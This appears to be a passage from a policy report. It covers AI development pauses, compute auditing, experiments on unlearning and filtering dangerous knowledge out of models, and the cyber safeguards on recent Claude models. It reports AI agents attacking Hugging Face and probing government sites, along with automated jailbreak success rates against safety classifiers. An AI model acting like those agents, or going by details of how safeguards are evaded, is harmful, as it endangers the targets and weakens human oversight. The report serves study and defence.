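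Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but they estimate that with additional measures auditors could still limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 20 percent for capabilities might be using 26, which is still far below 66. The estimate comes from analysing the design, and no auditor has yet tested the method on a company trying to deceive them. The hardest part is probably separating safety research from capabilities research, since a good deal of safety research also makes models more useful. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in the safety plans that California already requires, and later move them to financial filings or another channel where a false statement brings real liability.

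### What companies have done

Several companies have voluntarily slowed parts of their work. OpenAI did so after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after further incidents, it paused training of its most capable models and most other use of them with tools. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) that work would resume only once OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards.

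Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that for several weeks it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Its later measures accompanied two essays by its chief executive, Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei was worried by the Hugging Face attack and by the fact that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic and called for companies and governments to cooperate on other measures. Altman agreed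 and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. The company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research runs continued, and Amodei admits they will make up for some of the lost time.

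Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Safety work may continue during the wait. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The aim is to keep AI systems from designing their successors faster than people can examine them. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, and a 90-day wait would allow at most four. However, older models can still do research during the wait.

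The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants in federal law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block a release, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Finally, the law would slow capability growth directly. Amodei considers limiting the compute used for capability research, much as Dean and Larsen propose, but prefers to forbid training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match. States could pass stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm.

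### How much these trials show

The pauses show that a leading company can stop some work for a few weeks without collapsing. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, but *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, attributes some of that day's demand to index funds that had to buy the stock. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

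No one knows whether the pauses made anyone safer. No company has published measurements of risk before and after a pause, and there is no way to see what would have happened without one. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. It also says that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work.

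Evaluators inside the companies could check such claims. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators quite the access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

The delays are also short compared with the speed of development. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it had the year before. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait far too short. He supposes that models might reach a dangerous level after six more generations. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks,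 while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

### The case against slowing

Delay postpones the benefits of AI along with the dangers. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of general delay would lead to many preventable deaths. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is small, or that extra time would do little for safety research, could reasonably oppose delay on these grounds. Reallocating compute would do less harm because people could still use existing models, but treatments that depend on stronger models would still come later.

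A country that slows down may also lose its lead. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most. If the other American companies matched Anthropic's six-week delay, the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter controls on chips. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country.

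The White House has opposed slowing AI development. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). A year earlier David Sacks, then White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that suit it, a strategy known as regulatory capture. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that the company's leaders were sincere. Sincerity doesn't fully answer the charge, because a rule can protect large companies regardless of intent. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, doubts the charge because capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI is public.

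Some critics worry more about the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could halt it. An agency that can extend a waiting period indefinitely could favour one company or give in to political pressure. Amodei's proposals would need to limit the agency too, for example by making it publish its reasons for each extension and letting companies appeal to a court.

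## Experiments on removing dangerous abilities from a model

Capability removal targets only dangerous abilities, and researchers can test it far more directly than a treaty or a pause. They can prepare two models identically, remove an ability from one, and compare them. These experiments provide the strongest evidence on whether an ability can be removed, though nearly all use models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

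A useful experiment measures how much of the dangerous ability the model lost and what other abilities it lost as well. It should also measure how much work it takes to restore the dangerous ability.

### A test of dangerous knowledge

Researchers first needed a test that they could publish without teaching people to build weapons. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) spent more than $200,000 building one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which they describe in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Academics and consultants wrote its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a slightly shorter later version, with about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing earns 25 percent.

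The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, such as the history of bioweapons or the use of common hacking tools, but leave out the most dangerous details. To check that the public questions were a fair substitute for more dangerous ones, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. A low WMDP score is still more informative than a high one, because a model that doesn't know the facts probably can't help much with a weapon, but a model that knows them may be unable to combine them into a working plan.

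### Unlearning with RMU

Unlearning starts from a finished model. The most direct method, gradient ascent, reverses normal training by changing the weights to make the model worse at predicting dangerous text. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on harmless text, because otherwise it can ruin the model. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, methods of this kind still risk severe damage to general ability.

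Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which came out of the WMDP project, scrambles a model's activations for dangerous text and preserves them for everything else. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next as the model reads a text.

1. The developer makes a frozen copy of the model and collects two sets of text, one about the dangerous subject and one harmless.
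2. The model reads a dangerous passage. Training changes the weights so that the activations in one chosen layer move towards a random, meaningless target.
3. The model reads a harmless passage. Training penalises any difference between its activations and those of the frozen copy.
4. The developer repeats both kinds of training many times.

Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

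L = ‖M(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖M(x_r) − M₀(x_r)‖²

M gives the activations of the model being changed, and M₀ those of the frozen copy. The dangerous passage is x_f and the harmless one is x_r. The random direction is u. The constant c sets how far to push the activations along u, and α sets how strongly to protect other knowledge.

An early version, called CUT, used a more meaningful target. Li and colleagues told the model that it was a novice at something, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system to check its security), and then that it was an expert. They used the difference between the two sets of activations as the direction to push in. They tried CUT on two open-weight models, with 7 billion and 34 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after CUT. MMLU is a general test covering 57 subjects.

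| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

Scores on dangerous knowledge fell almost to the level of guessing, while general performance fell only slightly on average. But that loss was concentrated in a few subjects. Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science, while its scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped steeply. People who treat infections or defend networks need those subjects, so the model would be less useful to them. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

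They also checked whether the model still held knowledge that its answers didn't reveal. They trained a simple classifier to read answers from the model's activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that defeat a model's defences took fewer than 50 steps to succeed against the original Yi-34B, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. These results suggested the knowledge was gone. However, the prompt search used only one question from each subject, and neither test involved retraining the model.

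### Whether the knowledge had gone or was only hidden

Retraining gave a very different answer. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began by defining removal precisely. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has truly removed this fact, the weights should show no trace of whether the right answer was 1948 or 1949. In the language of information theory,

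I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the right answer, θ stands for the weights after the original training, and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

To estimate this, Deeb and Roger used facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and asked it about the rest. The retraining could not have taught the model the remaining facts, so if it answered correctly, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

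Deeb and Roger found that retraining could recover most of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. They tested RMU, a form of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers, mainly on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They retrained each model on 628 questions and tested it on another 157. The unlearned models reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This result applies to facts learned in pre-training and to unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated questions by no more than 5 percent. Stronger unlearning helped little. Much of the knowledge came back even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 25 percent.

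The 88 percent somewhat overstates the recovery, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. For example, if the original model scored 60 percent, an unlearned model at 88 percent of that would score about 53 percent. Guessing alone would score 25 percent, so the unlearned model would have recovered about four fifths of the original model's margin over guessing.

Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented facts. They fine-tuned a model on made-up birthdays and then made it unlearn them. With two of the three unlearning methods, retraining brought back less than 35 percent of the accuracy. Knowledge added late in training may be easier to erase, so researchers who test unlearning on invented facts can overestimate how well it removes knowledge from pre-training.

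The test is better at proving failure than success, because a method could hide each fact in a separate part of the network, and retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. But the methods that Deeb and Roger tested did not remove much knowledge, so they count as safeguards under the distinction between inability and control.

### Leaving dangerous text out of training

Data filtering tries to keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a larger scale than previous open studies, which had used models with fewer than 2 billion weights. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in what the filter had removed from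 their training data.

The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 percent of the total, passed without further checks. A small classifier then checked whether the rest were actually about dangerous subjects. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much compute as training.

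O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that skipped the classifier and discarded every document containing at least two listed terms. They used it for the first 500 billion training tokens of both main filtered models, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents. For the final 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialised text, the strong filter kept this rule and removed 9.36 percent, while the weak filter used the classifier again and removed 4.96 percent.

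O'Brien and colleagues needed a better test to measure the effect, because they found that always picking the longest answer would get 46 percent of the WMDP biology questions right. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others.

When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, an unlearning method that also disrupts activations, lowered the score slightly further. Outside biology, O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

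The main advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning throughout 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. Earlier protections had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking also lost its effect quickly when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which an innocent user might do while adapting it for another purpose. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

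This protection is modest in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens amount to less than 0.1 percent of the original training data, and each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They think finding good text to train on would be harder, since experts had to assemble the WMDP material at considerable expense. If they are right, filtering is most useful against people who lack expertise, who are also the people a knowledgeable model would help most.

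### Supplying the missing facts

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so filtering and circuit breaking protect against different things. But no model, even with both protections, resisted further training combined with supplied text.

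Filtering reduces what a model knows, but not its ability to learn from what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves. Their argument is good when the person needs a single fact. It is less convincing when an agent can search hundreds of papers and explain how they fit together, since finding and connecting the passages is then much of the work.

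A developer that keeps its weights private could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of restricted biology only for approved researchers. Those researchers would keep the benefits of that knowledge, and the developer would have to protect a database instead of a second model.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering by teaching the model false biology. They had another model rewrite dangerous papers to include errors, then added the altered papers to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect that the fake papers helped the models recognise the style of correct answers.

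### Evidence from Anthropic and smaller models

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested filtering its own pre-training data to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six kinds of classifier. The most accurate one on their test documents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but running it on the whole dataset would have cost too much, so they chose a much smaller model that was almost as accurate.

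The filtered model's score on WMDP was 30.8 percent, compared with 33.7 for an unfiltered one. Subtracting the 25 percent that guessing would earn gives

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33,

so filtering removed about a third of the knowledge that the test could detect. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose.

The result is weaker than that of O'Brien and colleagues, and the starting score was low, so there was less knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the removed knowledge. They found that a classifier's accuracy on test documents poorly predicts its effect. When they added the Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier as a second check, the model's dangerous knowledge slightly increased. They evaluated the classifiers on AI-written documents, which may be quite different from real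 training data.

Filters also remove some harmless text and miss some dangerous text. Bengio and colleagues list errors, high costs and damage to dataset quality among the difficulties of filtering. A long, harmless document may contain one dangerous paragraph, so a developer must either discard the whole document or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. *DETER* (2026), which studies other ways to suppress abilities during pre-training, reports that token-level filtering removed the target knowledge with less damage to the rest.

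Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). That paper is about models that process biological sequences instead of ordinary language. Developers already filter the training data for some of these models. Evo 2's training data, for example, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The language-model results may not carry over to biological models, because a user could retrain one on viral sequences rather than on text about viruses.

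### Confining an ability to removable weights

Another approach lets a model learn the dangerous material, but only in a part of the network that the developer can delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this. During training, each example produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust the model's weights. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments so that examples on a chosen subject change only the weights in a chosen region.

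Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved this method in *Beyond Data Filtering* and called their version Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They reserve a small set of weights in each layer for the dangerous subject. Text labelled as dangerous can change only the reserved weights. Text labelled as harmless trains the rest of the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the network learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole network in the usual way. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

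This method is meant to tolerate bad labels, which are a serious problem for filtering. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98 percent of hazardous biology text only if more than half of what it flags is harmless. To test what happens when dangerous text gets through, they trained models of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the dangerous subject. When they left some of the Spanish unlabelled, filtering quickly became less effective, while SGTM declined more slowly. The unlabelled Spanish still mostly changed the reserved weights. However, SGTM made the models slightly worse at English than filtering did.

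Shilov and colleagues then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on the English Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained one model on data without the biology articles and another on data that also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either way of filtering the data at the same level of other knowledge, but it needed about 6 percent more compute to reach that level.

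They also measured how much biology text each model had to read before it predicted such text as well as a normal model.

| Method | Tokens needed to restore biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM was therefore no harder to reverse than strict filtering, but it took seven times as long to reverse as RMU. Another advantage is that the developer has a complete model until it deletes the reserved weights. It could give that version to approved users and the reduced one to everyone else. The developer would then have to protect the complete version like any other dangerous model, so some risk would remain.

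### Distillation after unlearning

Unlearning may fail because it changes a model's outputs without changing much of what the model has stored. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, demonstrated this with a bilingual English-Korean model with 100 million weights. They also trained an ideal comparison model without any Korean data, then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the ideal one.

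The two models now behaved alike, so tests of behaviour alone could not have told them apart. But when Lee and colleagues trained both on Korean, the bilingual model recovered it much faster. They then trained a new network, starting from random weights, to match the ideal model in the same way, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the ideal model did.

The experiment suggests that developers can make unlearning last by applying an ordinary unlearning method and then distilling the resulting model into a new network. The new network learns by copying the first model's behaviour. Because the first model no longer shows the unwanted ability, the new network has little chance to acquire it.

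Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them through distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise and β sets its strength. When α is 0, nothing changes. As α rises towards 1, less of the old network survives, so the repair takes longer and the ability becomes harder to restore. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas filtering requires a judgment on every document.

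These were small, artificial tasks. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. The unwanted knowledge came back more slowly than with unlearning alone, but the model scored 4.88 percent lower on MMLU, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers repaired the model using only 0.015 percent as much text as its original training, and they expect a company with more compute to do better.

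### How the methods compare

The table combines results from different models and tests, so small differences between its rows mean little. The number of tokens needed to restore biology knowledge in the Wikipedia experiment is a fairer comparison, because Shilov and colleagues tested all four methods in the same setting.

| Method | What it removed | Cost to other abilities | Effort to restore it |
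|---|---|---|---|
| CUT and RMU (Li and colleagues; Deeb and Roger) | Nearly all WMDP knowledge that showed in answers | 1.5 to 3.9 points on MMLU, with large losses in virology and computer security | Retraining on 628 other questions restored at least 88 percent of accuracy |
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Knowledge related to biological threats, down to chance on one of two tests | No overall loss found outside biology | Held up against 305 million tokens, but not against facts in the prompt |
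| Filtering (Chen and colleagues) | A third of WMDP knowledge above chance | No significant loss | Not tested |
| SGTM (Shilov and colleagues) | Biology from Wikipedia | About 6 percent more compute for the same general knowledge | 92 million tokens |
| Unlearning and distillation (Lee and colleagues) | Korean, multiplication and division, some WMDP knowledge | 4.88 percent on MMLU in the 2-billion-weight model | In some small tests, about as much as if the model had never learned it |

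The methods that lasted best either kept the knowledge out of the surviving weights or rebuilt the network afterwards. Both are expensive for a company that has already trained a large model. A developer can apply RMU quickly to a finished model, but a better data filter helps only models trained later.

### Facts and general skills

Most of these experiments tried to remove facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works on scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. A model cannot easily infer which mutation helps a virus spread, so filtering out the papers that report it leaves the model without that information.

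Useful and malicious programs, by contrast, are written in the same languages and depend on the same understanding of how computers work. Some WMDP cybersecurity questions test the analysis of source code, which defenders also need. Leaving hacking manuals out of the training data would remove the names of tools and known tricks, but a model that programs well might still work out similar attacks from ordinary software documentation. To prevent that, a developer might have to remove much of what makes a coding model valuable.

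Some evidence suggests that developers can separate one skill from another. In another test, Lee and colleagues removed multiplication and division from a small model while trying to keep addition and subtraction. The best of their initial unlearning methods left the model with 1.3 percent accuracy on multiplication and division and 80 percent on addition and subtraction. Distillation then made the lost skill harder to relearn. But the line between examining a program to fix it and examining it to attack it is less clear than the line between multiplication and addition.

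It is also harder to show that a model has lost a skill than that it has lost facts. Deeb and Roger's test depends on separate facts, so that learning some of them doesn't help with the rest. Practice on one coding problem helps with others, so a skill like coding can't be divided this way. Deeb and Roger therefore had to leave skill-based questions out of their version of WMDP.

Published results on cybersecurity are therefore less informative than those on biology. Li and colleagues' two models began with cybersecurity scores of only 43 and 46 percent, so they had less to lose. The way researchers report scores can also hide a difference between the subjects. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines the percentages for biology (B) and cybersecurity (C) in one figure,

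√((B² + C²) / 2).

A model that had fallen to 25 percent in biology but still scored 45 percent in cybersecurity would get 36 percent overall, which looks like a moderate success in both. None of the WMDP tests required a model to break into a computer, and knowing the name of an attack is neither necessary nor sufficient for carrying it out.

### Knowledge and aims

Like other capability limits, removing knowledge does not improve a system's aims, and filtering training data has worked poorly on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another group that had filtered out toxic and harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than unfiltered ones. Earlier research had found that some filtered models were easier to trick with prompts after safety training. One explanation is that a model must recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien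 and colleagues think this applies to tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, which don't depend on exact knowledge. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

Labelling bad text may influence a model's behaviour better than hiding that text from the model. In a 2023 experiment described in *DETER*, Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pre-training and found this more effective than adding them later by fine-tuning. The most successful version, conditional training, labels each passage as good or bad and trains the model on both. But it would be a poor way to prevent misuse, because the model still learns the dangerous facts.

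Chen and colleagues also suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI system might deceive its developers or cheat on its training tasks, though they did not test this. A model that had never read about such strategies might be less able and less inclined to use them. However, a capable system could invent them itself.

### From small models to frontier models

The largest model in these experiments had 34 billion weights. Among the models trained from scratch on filtered data, the largest with a published size had 6.9 billion. Some current models have trillions. Unlearning researchers have been slow to adopt newer models. *UnlearningSoup*, which appeared in September 2026, still used Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023.

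Some trends suggest that removal gets easier as models grow. Rathi and Radford found this for filtering, and Shilov and colleagues found that larger models leaked less of the dangerous knowledge out of the reserved weights. But Shilov and colleagues tested only models with 8 million to 64 million weights. Extending their trend to a model with a trillion weights assumes that it holds across a more than ten-thousandfold increase in size.

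Other effects could work in the opposite direction. Larger models learn more from each example, so the few dangerous documents that a filter misses may teach them more. They may also need less text to relearn a subject. And a model that reasons well might work out the missing information from related knowledge, as Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could. *Deep Ignorance* is a weak test of that possibility, because its unfiltered model scored only 50 percent on WMDP biology.

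The small models also lacked much of what makes current systems useful. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that could complete text but had not been trained to follow instructions, and did not let them use tools or work through long problems. The filtered models could already use an abstract placed in the prompt, so a system that searches for its own sources could probably recover more of the removed knowledge. That system might also have learned to solve unfamiliar problems during post-training, which filtering the pre-training data would not affect.

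Finally, each experiment covers only the recovery methods that were tried. O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get out of a model, because someone might find a better way to retrain it. This uncertainty is greatest for open-weight models, since people can keep trying for years after release.

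## Public models with some abilities reduced or blocked

Companies have also tried to limit dangerous abilities in the models they sell, which are more capable than those in the experiments. In 2026 Anthropic tried two ways of reducing hacking skills during training. It also sold its strongest model to the public with filters that block those skills, and OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra. It is hard to tell how much the limits in training achieved, because a company has little commercial reason to train a second copy of a model without them for comparison.

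### Reducing hacking skills in Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after deciding to restrict a stronger model, Mythos Preview, because of its hacking skills. Anthropic wanted to test new safeguards on a less capable model first. In the announcement, it said that during training it had also "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them more than other abilities. Anthropic didn't explain the method there or say how much difference it made.

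To isolate the effect of the attempted reduction, Anthropic would have to train a second copy of Opus 4.7 without it and give both copies the same tests. The available comparisons are less direct. One uses CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws in open-source software from descriptions. The security blog jcmunera reports that Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1 percent and Mythos Preview 83.1 percent, and calls the gap intentional. But Mythos Preview is more capable in general, so it would probably have scored higher even if Anthropic had not tried to weaken Opus 4.7.

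A comparison with the previous model, Opus 4.6, is more suggestive. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged that the two had similar cyber ability, although Opus 4.7 was more capable overall. One would normally expect cyber ability to rise with general ability, so Anthropic's attempt to limit it may have had some effect. If so, it kept Opus 4.7 level with its predecessor rather than making it less dangerous, and the effect was short-lived. The next model, Opus 4.8, scored 78.1 percent on CyberGym, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That is exactly halfway between the scores of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

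### Leaving hacking out of Opus 5's training

Anthropic took a simpler approach with Opus 4.8 and with Claude Opus 5, which it released on 24 July. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training either model on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still improved substantially at them, which Anthropic attributes to the model's greater general ability.

The table compares both models with Mythos 5, a more expensive model that Anthropic offers only to vetted customers. Most of the figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, and all are for the models with their safeguards switched off. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw, for example to run an attacker's code.

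| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% or 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
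| OSS-Fuzz: targets for which it built a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench: simulated attacks with several stages completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic's June system card gives Opus 4.8 a score of 61.5 percent for finding flaws, but the July card gives 38.5 percent. The two figures add up to exactly 100, so one of the cards may have reported the share of failures by mistake. Opus 5's improvement on that test was either 18 or 41 percentage points, depending on which figure is correct.

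Leaving out cyber training did not keep the ability from growing. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both lacked that training, yet Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits for Chrome's engine and Opus 5 produced 99. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, also probably owes its cyber skill to general ability rather than targeted training. The share of CyScenarioBench attacks completed by models without targeted cyber training ranges from 3.3 percent, for Sonnet 5, to 33.7 percent, depending on their general ability. This supports the suspicion that a model good enough at ordinary programming will learn much of what it needs for hacking.

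Leaving out the training may still have weakened Opus 5's ability to build exploits. It finds flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but turns fewer of them into complete exploits. A general lack of ability does not easily explain the gap, because Opus 5 matches or beats the public version of Mythos 5 on many tests of coding and office work. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz also attributes the model's weakness at attacks partly to the missing training. But Mythos 5, which costs twice as much to use, is also better at long, independent research tasks, and the same strengths could help it build exploits.

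The gap also disappears in some tests. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on a simulated attack that started inside a company network. Opus 5 completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for Mythos 5. On a better-protected network, Opus 5 got one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The institute judged the two similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks. Nobody was defending the test networks, so real ones might be harder to attack.

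Anthropic added filters to Opus 5 similar to those on the public version of Mythos 5. Its case for releasing Opus 5 therefore depends partly on those filters, and not only on the abilities the model lacks because of the missing training.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic released that public version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which has the same weights. Anyone could use Fable 5, except during a period when a government order took it offline. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. It also planned to give selected biologists a version with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones.

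The cyber safeguard works in three steps.

1. A probe, which is a simple detector, reads the model's activations in every conversation and looks for signs of harmful cyber work.
2. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it. The two verdicts together determine whether to block the request.
3. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked request instead, and the user sees a notice. Software that connects directly to Fable 5 receives a refusal and a reason, unless its developer has turned on the switch to another model.

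Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to distil the model, and work on building frontier models.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so they allow a controlled comparison, which is missing for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. The comparison measures only how well the safeguards work, because both versions have the same underlying ability. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of Fable 5's 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

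These figures come from tests in which nobody tried to evade the safeguards. Anthropic also tested whether an automated attacker could get models to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5. A public competition received about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks most or all harmful cyber tasks. However, the model that participants attacked was Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and they could not fully automate their attempts.

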